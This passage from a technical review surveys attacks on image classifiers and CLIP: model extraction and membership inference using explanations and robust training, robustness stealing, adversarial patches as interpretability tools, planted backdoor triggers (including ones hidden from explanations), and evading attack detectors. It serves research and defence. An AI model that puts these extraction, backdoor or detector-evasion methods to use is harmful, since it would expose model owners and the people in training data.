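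The third route threatens the privacy of the person in the picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used saliency maps to help reconstruct private images in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021). This can work even if the model never trained on the image, because a saliency map often preserves the position and shape of what the image shows.

### Training membership

Explanations can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient-based explanations leak significant information. Models are often more confident about their training images, and higher confidence makes the gradient of the probability smaller. In a one-layer model this gradient is p(1 − p)w, so it is about 21 times as large for a new image with p = 0.7 as for a training image with p = 0.99. An attacker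 can therefore guess membership from how much the values in a gradient map vary. In this example the probability alone reveals just as much, so the map helps the attacker only if the service withholds exact probabilities. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, found that seven explanation methods all allowed membership inference, and four also exposed training records. However, they chose methods whose output includes values from the training data.

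### Defences

Adding noise to explanations has often failed to prevent copying. In *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the accuracy of their copies by only 0.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on SVHN. Noise did not stop the AUTOLYCUS attack either. If the service adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can average 100 explanation maps of the same image, which reduces the noise to a tenth. In *XRAND*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) randomise explanations to hide which features matter most, but their published tests cover backdoor attacks, not copying.

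Counterfactuals may be easier to protect. Fatima Ezzeddine and colleagues generated them with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one training record can affect the result. This lowered the copies' fidelity towards the level reached without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals remained partly useful.

Training a model with differential privacy protects its training records, but an attacker can still copy the model, because copying doesn't depend on any one record. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) found that this training made explanation-based membership attacks much less successful without lowering accuracy, but did not test whether the explanations remained useful.

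Query limits slow an attacker down, but they work less well when each answer reveals more about the model. No limit can protect a linear classifier that returns exact gradients, because the first answer reveals its weights.

### Public explanations and internal audits

A customer may only want to know which part of a photograph mattered, while an engineer auditing the model for hidden flaws may need exact gradients. For an ImageNet photograph, an exact gradient map contains 150,528 values and a 7 by 7 heat map contains 49. Coarse maps still carry some risk, since Yan, Hou and colleagues also used Grad-CAM for copying, but each one gives an attacker fewer numbers to learn from. Before releasing any explanation, the owner can test how well the best known attacks work with and without it.

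A company can restrict exact gradients to its own staff or to outside auditors who have agreed to keep them secret. The main risks are then insiders and stolen reports, so access controls and early deletion matter more than limits on queries. The drawback is that the public has to trust the auditors. Coarse public maps are a poor check on their findings, particularly as an owner can train a model to produce misleading explanations. Auditors also have to be careful about what they publish, because a single exact gradient map would disclose all the weights of a linear classifier. Milli and colleagues copied a small CIFAR-10 network with about 100 such maps.

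## What robust training does to model theft and data privacy

Adversarial training changes the scores that an image classifier returns. Outsiders who can query the classifier can use those scores to copy it or to find out which pictures it was trained on. Robust training could therefore protect a model's predictions from attack while making the model easier to copy and its training data less private.

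### Copying robust classifiers

In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) compared how easily an attacker can copy ordinary and robust versions of the same classifier. The ordinary versions were a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. To make the robust versions, they added adversarial examples from one-step attacks or PGD to the training set and retrained the networks.

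They copied each original with the Knockoff Nets method, which trains a copy on the original's output scores. They sent up to 50,000 unrelated images, using downscaled ImageNet photographs for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers and Fashion-MNIST clothing images for the digit classifier. The copies had different architectures from the originals. The table shows the copies' fidelity on SVHN.

| Original (training budget) | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
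|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 72.0% | 84.8% |
| One-step attack, 0.05 | 61.4% | 76.8% | 86.9% |
| One-step attack, 0.10 | 63.4% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step attack, 0.15 | 61.9% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 63.4% | 75.6% | 87.4% |
| PGD, 0.10 | 65.8% | 76.8% | 86.3% |
| PGD, 0.15 | 63.3% | 75.3% | 85.5% |

Khaled and colleagues report that, in the best cases across the three data sets, copies of robust models reach up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of non-robust models, with less than 0.75 times as many queries. The largest gain in the table is a factor of 1.14, with 15,000 queries. With 50,000 queries, the largest is only 1.03.

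The robust SVHN originals were also slightly more accurate on unchanged images than the ordinary one, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. This may be because Khaled and colleagues made the adversarial examples beforehand instead of generating them against the model as it learned. The extra images may have served mainly as additional training data. A control network trained with equally large random perturbations would show whether the gain depends on robustness.

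### Smoother boundaries or softer scores

If robustness does make copying easier, a simpler decision boundary may be one reason. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that a robust model takes fewer queries to copy because it gives the same prediction to neighbouring inputs. For example, if the input is a single number between 0 and 1, finding every stretch with the same label takes about ten evenly spaced queries when each stretch is at least 0.1 long, but about a thousand when a stretch can be as short as 0.001.

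Another possible reason is that robust models return softer probabilities, which give the attacker more information than a score of 1 for a single class. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had zero loss on about 23% of images, so it gave the correct class a probability of 1. Repeating the copying experiment with labels only would separate the two explanations, because only the advantage from softer scores should disappear.

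Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) later got mixed results when they copied adversarially trained models on four data sets. They did this in *AMULET*, a software library for testing how defences affect other risks. The table gives the copies' fidelity. The figures for originals trained without adversarial training come from another of their experiments, so the comparison is rough.

| Data set | Ordinary | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 |
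|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Faces (LFW) | 94.6% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The evidence that robust models are easier to steal is weak, and it depends on the data set and the kind of training. Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training often raises fidelity and may make theft easier. Fidelity rises with the budget on three data sets, but only on Fashion-MNIST is it fairly consistently higher than for ordinary originals. The 99.7% fidelity for faces is weaker evidence than it looks, since the accuracy of that original had fallen from 83% to 66%, possibly because it gave nearly every picture the same label, which would make it trivial to copy.

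### Stealing robustness itself

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so someone who steals a model may want to copy its robustness as well as its accuracy. Khaled and colleagues found that copies of robust models withstood adversarial examples about as well as the originals did, and better than copies of ordinary models. However, their explanation of this result implies that they designed the adversarial examples to fool the originals. A copy with a different architecture may resist those examples but still fail against examples designed to fool the copy itself.

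Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, say that most existing copying attacks fail to transfer robustness. They designed one for this purpose that needs only labels. The attacker looks for images near the decision boundary by repeatedly changing an image to make the copy less certain:

$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(\hat f(x^t))\big),$$

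where H is the entropy of the copy's predicted probabilities, which is high when several classes are about equally likely. The attacker then asks the original to label these high-entropy examples and trains the copy on the answers. They compared this with three alternatives, using a robust ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 as the original and 5,000 CIFAR-100 images as the starting material.

| How the attacker trains the copy | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under PGD |
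|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the original's labels | 34.2% | 22.6% |
| Adversarial examples, labelled by the original | 34.8% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain examples, pushed towards equal probabilities for all classes | 44.0% | 15.8% |
| High-entropy examples | 49.4% | 19.6% |

High-entropy examples gave the best average of the two accuracies. Their advantage in robustness over uncertain examples comes more from the lack of a limit on the size of the changes than from the entropy objective. In tests with another architecture for the copy, robust accuracy was 19.0% with high-entropy examples. It fell to 18.3% with the older objective, and to 15.9% when Yuan and colleagues limited the changes as the older method does. A thief doesn't need this limit, since the queries don't have to look natural.

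In the full attack, a generator makes the starting images, so the attacker needs no photographs. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 77.9% accuracy on unchanged images and 39.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.6% and 47.9% for the original. So returning only labels does not prevent the theft of robustness. The attacker can also use the robust copy to prepare adversarial examples against the original, a task for which an ordinary copy works poorly.

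### Membership inference against robust models

The evidence on privacy is stronger. Song and colleagues tested whether robust training makes it easier to tell which images a model trained on. In their simplest attack, the attacker guesses that an image was in the training set if the model gives its correct label a probability of at least τ. If half of the tested images are training images, the attacker's accuracy is

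$$A=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Big(P_{\text{train}}\big[f_y(x)\ge\tau\big]-P_{\text{new}}\big[f_y(x)\ge\tau\big]\Big),$$

where f_y(x) is the probability of the correct label. A second attack first runs PGD on the image and applies the threshold to the altered version. The table shows the better of the two attacks for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 8/255. Guessing would give 50%.

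| Training | Accuracy, training / test images | Accuracy under PGD, training / test images | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% / 95.0% | 0% / 0% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 100% / 87.3% | 96.1% / 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial training with a distance penalty | 100% / 90.1% | 40.6% / 25.9% | 67.2% |
| TRADES | 99.5% / 88.0% | 76.1% / 46.5% | 67.1% |

Adversarial training with PGD increased the attacker's advantage over random guessing about whether an image was in the training set from 7.4 to 25.7 points, a factor of 3.5. Song and colleagues attribute this to a gap in robustness between training and test images. Adversarial training teaches the network to make stable predictions around every training image, but much of this stability does not extend to new images. An attacker could therefore guess "training image" whenever the model still classifies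 the image correctly under PGD. The PGD-trained network does so for 96.1% of training images and 46.6% of test images, so this guess would be right ½ + ½(0.961 − 0.466) = 74.7% of the time, almost as often as the best attack.

Further experiments support this explanation. Membership inference accuracy fell to 67.2% when Song and colleagues used adversarial examples for only half of the training images, and to 66.5% when they trained with a smaller perturbation budget of 2/255. They also retrained networks without certain images and found that the robust network's confidence in the missing images changed more than the standard network's, so each training image had more influence on the robust network.

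They also tested three defences that train networks for certified robustness. On a set of 1,900 photographs of 38 faces, one defence raised the accuracy of membership inference from 55.9% to 76.1%. But on Fashion-MNIST, the attacks were at most 52.7% accurate against certified networks, compared with 57.1% against the ordinary one. The certified networks classified only 75% to 90% of their own training images correctly, so they had learned too little about individual images to reveal which ones they were trained on.

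Song and colleagues reduced the privacy leakage from adversarial training by adding a term that keeps the network's outputs for original and attacked images similar. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised accuracy under PGD from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered membership inference accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5%. The resulting network also leaked less than an ordinary one, though it was five percentage points less accurate on unchanged images. Song and colleagues leave open whether robustness and privacy conflict in principle, but this result is good evidence that the two don't have to.

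Robust training may also help attackers reconstruct training data. Duddu and colleagues cite two studies that found this, and attribute it to the interpretable gradients of robust models. If the gradient for a person's class looks like a face, following it can lead to a recognisable picture of that person.

### What newer membership attacks add

Recent work on models that were not adversarially trained supports the link between membership inference and the training gap. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that attacks succeed more often when the gap between training and test accuracy is larger. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the success of LiRA, a leading attack, is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss.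 The owner of a robust model could use this ratio to monitor the risk without running an attack.

A simple confidence threshold can still outperform newer attacks. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues reached 81.9% attack accuracy with a threshold and 74.2% with LiRA. These figures are for an auditor who knows which images were used for training and can choose the best threshold. When the attacker had to estimate the threshold from other models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.2% to 60.7%. Song and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each model, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse than they reported.

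Average accuracy also doesn't show how certain an attacker can be about particular people. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how many training images an attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of new images. On CIFAR-100, the confidence-threshold attack identified 8.7% of the training images. Song and colleagues did not report this measure, so their results don't show how many of a robust model's training images an attacker could identify at that error rate.

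A small generalisation gap does not guarantee privacy either. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, note that models that generalise well can still leak information about a small part of their training data. Regularising a robust model may lower the average risk but still leave a few unusual images exposed.

Protecting privacy can also harm robustness. Duddu and colleagues report that training with differential privacy tends to leave training images closer to the decision boundary, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. Such training can also mask gradients. However, Duddu and colleagues cite one study in which well-chosen training settings produced models that were both private and robust.

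### Fingerprints and watermarks

A model's owner can use adversarial examples as a fingerprint to recognise a stolen copy. The owner prepares images that the original misclassifies in a particular way, sends them to the suspected model, and checks whether it makes the same mistakes. If the suspected model repeated 80 out of 100 mistakes and independently trained models repeated only about five, the match would be strong evidence of copying.

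This works only if the adversarial examples transfer to copies but not to independent models. Ordinary PGD examples transfer too widely. In Nakkiran's tests on CIFAR-10, about half of them fooled a newly trained network, so an owner who used them might accuse an innocent competitor. Examples that exploit a quirk of one network might not fool even a real copy. Researchers therefore search for examples that meet both conditions, which they call conferrable adversarial examples.

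Adversarial training can interfere with fingerprinting, whether the owner or the thief uses it. If the owner's model is robust, it makes few mistakes on slightly altered images, so the owner has fewer mistakes to build a fingerprint from. If the thief trains the copy adversarially, it may stop making the original's mistakes.

Another check, called dataset inference, compares how far the owner's training images and new images lie from the suspected model's decision boundary. The distances should differ between the two groups if the model was derived from the owner's data. Waheed and colleagues cite work by Szyller, Asokan and others in which fingerprints based on decision boundaries failed in the presence of adversarial training. Citing Szyller and Asokan, they add that adversarial training would also affect conferrable examples. One might instead expect dataset inference to work better on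 robust models, because adversarial training strengthens this kind of signal, which membership inference also uses.

A model's owner can watermark it during training, usually by adding unusual images with chosen labels, and later test whether a suspected copy gives those labels. Duddu and colleagues note that watermarking conflicts with adversarial training. For example, a watermark might be a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 4/255 and changes the model's label from "cat" to "ship". Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 requires the model to answer "cat" for the same picture. A larger pattern avoids this contradiction, but the model still needs spare capacity to memorise it, and robust training also needs a lot of capacity.

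### A framework for side effects

Duddu and colleagues try to predict such side effects from overfitting and memorisation. They list factors that influence these two causes, such as the size of the training set, and record how each factor relates to every defence and every risk. If a defence and a risk both go with more of the same factor, the framework suggests that the defence increases the risk. If they go in opposite directions, it suggests a decrease. These are their entries for adversarial training and membership inference:

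| Factor | Adversarial training goes with | Membership inference is easier with | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | More | Less | Decrease |
| Number of rare classes | Less | More | Decrease |
| Reliance on stable features | More | Less | Decrease |
| Distance of training images from the boundary | More | Less | Decrease |
| Difference in behaviour between training and new images | More | More | Increase |
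| Model capacity | More | More | Increase |

Song and colleagues usually found an increase, so four of the six factors point the wrong way. The framework gets the right answer only if an expert decides that the difference in behaviour between training and new images matters most. That choice is sensible because membership inference exploits this difference, but it means the prediction comes largely from the expert's knowledge of the attack.

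Duddu and colleagues tested their two predictions on census records:

- **Fairness training should make inputs harder to reconstruct.** The attacker tries to recover a person's record from the model's output. With ten attributes per record, training the model to treat groups equally raised the reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, but lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. As they expected, the effect vanished with 20 or 30 attributes.
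- **Explanations should reveal properties of the training set.** The attacker uses a model's explanations to tell whether half of its training records were of women or some other share. The attack beat guessing for most shares. When the choice was between 50% and 10% women, accuracy with Integrated Gradients was 81.1% for 15 attributes and 50.4% for 35.

Both results agree with the predictions, but neither involves images or adversarial training. The second compares an attack that uses explanations with guessing, not with an attack that uses the model's predictions, so it does not show that releasing explanations adds to the risk.

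Duddu and colleagues' framework does not explain model theft well. The only factor it links to both adversarial training and theft is model capacity. Robust models need more capacity and larger models are harder to copy, which suggests that robust training should make theft harder. Khaled and colleagues found the opposite. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has too few factors to settle this case.

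It also made no firm prediction about attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden trait such as race. Duddu and colleagues expected two factors to make adversarial training reduce this risk, but thought a third might outweigh them. In tests by Waheed and colleagues, the attacks on census records improved by only about two points. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at a budget of 0.06 but fell to 67.8% at 0.1, and results varied widely between runs.

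## Using attacks to find out what a model has learned

Robustness and interpretability are also connected by how researchers study them. Researchers learn something about an image classifier when they search for inputs that fool it, and they can often work out how to fool it if they know what its internal features respond to. Casper counts both among the links between interpretability and adversaries.

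### Why pixel perturbations tell people little

An ordinary adversarial example proves that a model has a weakness, but people can rarely use it to describe that weakness in a useful way. The perturbation usually looks like noise, and because it is made for one image, it doesn't show which other images the model will get wrong.

This is much the same problem as with noisy saliency maps, because people usually can't interpret an attack if they can't interpret the gradient it is based on. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that several saliency methods have counterparts among attacks. An attacker can use SmoothGrad's averaged map in place of the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients, like PGD, uses gradients from a series of images.

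When a network has been adversarially trained, PGD with a large perturbation budget produces recognisable objects in the image. To learn about an ordinary network from attacks, researchers have to restrict the attack to recognisable features.

### Attacks made of recognisable features

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did this with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. The generator builds a picture in several layers, and changing the activations in one of those layers, called latents, tends to change shapes, colours and textures instead of isolated pixels. In their most successful version, the generator draws a square patch, which they paste into photographs. They look for the change δ to the latents that minimises

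$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big].$$

A pastes the patch into a photograph x at a random location l after a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a blur. C is the classifier under attack, and L is small when C predicts the target class. Because the formula averages over many photographs, locations and transformations, the patch can't depend on the details of any one image. The last term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Optional extra terms reward a patch that looks realistic and resembles some class other than the target. Without them, the search for a patch that makes C classify photographs as "fly" might produce a picture of a fly.

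The classifier was a ResNet50 for ImageNet, and each patch covered a sixteenth of the image. For comparison, Casper and colleagues pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class, and the network gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%. They also printed the best ten of 100 generated patches and photographed each next to nine everyday objects. In these photographs, the network gave the target class an average probability of 31%, although the results varied widely.

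Some patches directly revealed what the model associated with a class. Patches for "barbershop" contained the stripes of a barber's pole, which are a sensible cue, but patches for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, an association that is a harmful bias.

### Testing the explanation with real objects

A patch may contain something recognisable and still fool the network for another reason. Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, but the network might have responded to a faint texture within them. To test whether the circles mattered, Casper and colleagues chose a real object that resembled the patches, a traffic light, and pasted a picture of it into photographs of bees. In one example, the network went from 55% confident that the photograph showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly. Similarly, pasting a blue object into pictures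 of Indian elephants could make the network answer "African elephant".

To make these copy/paste attacks, a person has to understand the mistake well enough to reproduce it with an object that no algorithm has optimised, so the attacks are better evidence than an explanation that sounds plausible. But the researchers chose the objects themselves and tried up to ten pictures for most of the attacks. For each attack, they then displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which it raised the target class's probability most. The experiment shows that the method can produce correct predictions, but not how often it does or whether other people could use it.

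Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the search for objects to use in copy/paste attacks. Their method, SNAFUE, generates adversarial patches and records how the network represents them in its second-to-last layer. It then searches 265,457 natural image patches for those with the most similar representations, leaving out any that the network associates with the target class. It tests the best 300 on photographs and keeps ten. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine of the copy/paste attacks the researchers knew of on ImageNet classifiers, usually with objects like those people had found by hand.

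They also ran SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 for 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected, 6.9% changed the prediction to the target class in at least half of the photographs. Patches cut from pictures of the target class itself did so 10.4% of the time. Some of the discoveries are easy to understand. For example, patches showing young children make the network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle, presumably because children appear in many of the training pictures of tricycles.

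The method worked much less well for unrelated classes. To study how a vehicle's vision system might overlook pedestrians, the researchers tried to make the model mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects. Only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded in at least half of the photographs.

All these methods look for features that a person can recognise, and those based on a generator can find only features that the generator can produce. All of them miss the invisible patterns that ordinary networks also use. Such attacks can therefore explain particular mistakes, but they can't fully describe what a network has learned.

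### Planting triggers to test the tools

It is hard to grade an interpretability tool on a real flaw, because nobody knows in advance what the flaw is. Casper and colleagues therefore planted flaws in a ResNet50 by poisoning its training data. They gave it 12 backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class:

- **Patches.** Four triggers are small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog".
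- **Styles.** Four triggers redraw the whole image in the style of another picture, such as a close-up of elephant skin.
- **Natural features.** Four triggers are objects that already appear in some photographs, such as a fork that makes the network answer "cicada".

They first tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a patch trigger, and measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in the output, consistently beat an edge detector. This was an easy test, because someone looking for an unknown flaw usually has no image that contains the trigger.

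The other nine tools generate or select pictures without examples of the trigger. Five came from earlier work on recovering triggers or visualising neurons, and four, including SNAFUE, were based on adversarial patches. For each tool, 100 people saw ten of its pictures per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together.

No single tool helped people find the right answer more than half the time. The record was 49%, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the web page of a competition that followed, while random guessing would give 12.5%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, a score of 49% would mean they recognised about 42% of the triggers. The tools based on recognisable adversarial features were among the best, but no tool worked for the style triggers. People did slightly better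 with all the pictures together than with the best single tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Finding a real flaw would be harder. The researchers gave the tools the class that each trigger produced, but an engineer might have to search all 1,000 classes. An engineer also wouldn't have a list of eight possible answers to choose from, and Casper and colleagues note that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations.

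### Results since 2023

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which entrants tested new tools on the same 12 backdoors and tried to find four secret natural-feature triggers without a list of options. An improved patch generator set a new record and found all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). TextCAVs, which measures how strongly a class score responds to concepts named in words, also found all four, while SNAFUE found only the spoon.

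Both entries that found all four compared the poisoned network with a clean one. This comparison helps a lot in finding a planted trigger, because a concept that affects only the poisoned network is suspicious. It would help less with an ordinary flaw, since a clean network trained on the same photographs would probably have it too.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, gives detailed results for FEUD, the runner-up in the competition. FEUD optimises an adversarial patch, has another model describe it, and then uses a diffusion model to make the patch look more natural. The table compares how reliably the triggers worked with how often people recognised them from FEUD's pictures.

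| Kind of trigger | Trigger changes the prediction | People recognise it, average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% to 98% | 59% | 17%, 92% |
| Style | 82% to 100% | 12.5% | 5%, 27% |
| Natural feature | 31% to 43% | 63% | 3%, 88% |

The style triggers worked reliably, but people did no better than chance at recognising them. People recognised natural features most often, even though these had a much weaker effect on the network. How strongly a network responds to something is evidently a poor guide to whether people can recognise it.

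FEUD's pictures could also mislead. Only 3% of people recognised the apple, far below chance. FEUD's description for the jaguar-skin style mentioned a dog, probably because the backdoor's target class was a breed of dog. So making a patch look more natural can make it show less accurately what the network responds to.

In the same programme, Reese and colleagues tested whether an ordinary attack would rediscover triggers planted in traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised small patches on the signs and examined those that fooled a poisoned network more than 80% of the time. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most also looked like it. But once they excluded the patches that had rediscovered a trigger, attacks worked about equally well on clean and poisoned networks, so a successful patch does not prove that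 someone planted a backdoor.

### Predicting failures from internal features

Researchers can also start from a network's internal features and predict which inputs will fool it. In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases, which are maps made of many small pictures, each showing what a typical combination of internal activations responds to. They compared the features that the network associates with two similar classes and found objects that change the prediction when pasted into a photograph. These copy/paste attacks are among the nine that SNAFUE reproduced. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas described single neurons in words and used the weights to see which classes each neuron supports. An unexpected combination of neuron and class suggests a copy/paste attack.

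The most detailed example concerns CLIP, which learns to read as well as to recognise objects by matching pictures from the web with their captions. A written word can therefore override what the picture shows. CLIP classifies a picture of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written across it.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) located the parts of CLIP responsible for this. CLIP divides an image into patches and collects information from them in a summary vector. Each layer has several attention heads, which control which patches contribute. The researchers wrote a wrong label on each image and trained linear classifiers to predict either the object or the written word from the summary vector at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the classifier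 identified the word more than 99% of the time.

Hufe and colleagues then measured how much of each head's attention went to patches that contained text. A few heads, all in the second half of the model, attended to text more than the others. To test whether these heads cause the mistakes, the researchers changed how much the heads drew from the image. The more the heads drew from it, the more written words influenced the prediction.

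Switching off at most a tenth of all heads raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading words by up to 22 points, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by less than one point. The researchers chose the heads partly by how much this improved accuracy on such pictures, so the improvement on real photographs of objects with misleading labels is better evidence. Switching off heads also made a medical model for skin lesions less easily misled by words. However, the model can no longer read well, which matters if its task involves signs or documents.

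Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled images. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head and looked at which pictures activated each entry. The pictures that activate an entry for Siamese cats look alike, but those that activate an entry for a printed word share little except the word, so entries of the second kind identify heads that respond to text. Weakening these heads improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

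Gabriel Goh and colleagues had already described these attacks in 2021, so neither study discovered the failure. But researchers in both studies predicted how changing certain heads would affect it, and their experiments confirmed the prediction. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map that only highlights the writing.

### Detecting attacks from explanations

If attacks leave traces in a network's internal activity, a detector could look for them. One version of the method by Liu, Ye and colleagues works this way. It measures the size φ of a reading head's output, compares it with the average μ and standard deviation σ for text-free images, and suppresses the head only if

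$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta.$$

With a suitable threshold θ, the heads work normally on most images and shut down when text in an image triggers an unusually strong response. Other detectors check for unusual saliency maps.

Such a detector may fail if the attacker knows how it works. Suppose g is the gradient of the attacker's objective and h is the gradient of the detector's score. A small ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can raise the objective by ε‖g‖. To leave the detector's score unchanged, the attacker removes the part of g that points along h, which reduces the gain to

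$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\sqrt{1-\cos^2(g,h)}.$$

If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.5, the attack keeps 87% of its effect. Even at 0.9 it keeps 44%, so a perturbation a little more than twice as large restores the full effect. This calculation assumes small perturbations and a detector with a usable gradient. It suggests that a detector provides lasting protection only if almost every perturbation that changes the prediction also changes the detector's score.

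Zhang and colleagues' result is consistent with this. After they adapted their attack on saliency maps to the detector, the detector missed it in most cases.

An attacker who controls training can do even more. *Birds look like cars* (2025) planted backdoors in medical image classifiers that explain each prediction by showing which parts of the image resemble learned examples. A trigger could change the diagnosis from abnormal to normal without appearing in the explanation, though some attempts failed to change the prediction or to hide the trigger.

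Internal features can still help repair a model once the owner knows what to look for. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds a direction in the network's activations that represents the trigger and uses it to remove the backdoor. Finding the direction requires knowing the trigger, so this method can't warn an owner who suspects nothing.

### Useful to each other, but not the same

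Attacks can be good interpretability tools even if robustness and interpretability are different properties. The ResNet50 in the 2021 experiments was an ordinary network, fragile and hard to interpret, and attacks revealed some of its associations without making it any less fragile. To make their patches easier to interpret, the researchers used robust networks, in this case adversarially trained classifiers, to judge what the patches looked like.

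Understanding a weakness doesn't remove it either. Finding the attention heads that CLIP uses to read text did not make the model harder to mislead with written words until researchers changed those heads. The change addresses only written words, and there is no obvious reason it should stop PGD.

Robustness can interfere with backdoor detection. In one round of the backdoor programme, Reese and colleagues examined 144 clean networks and found six that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged as poisoned. Of the training settings tested, only the strength of adversarial training clearly set these six apart. The pattern did not appear in every round, and the cause is uncertain. It may be that attacks on robust networks have to use larger, more recognisable features, which a detector can mistake for planted triggers. If so, adversarial training makes a network's backdoors harder for a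 detector to tell from its normal features, while also making its gradients easier for people to read.
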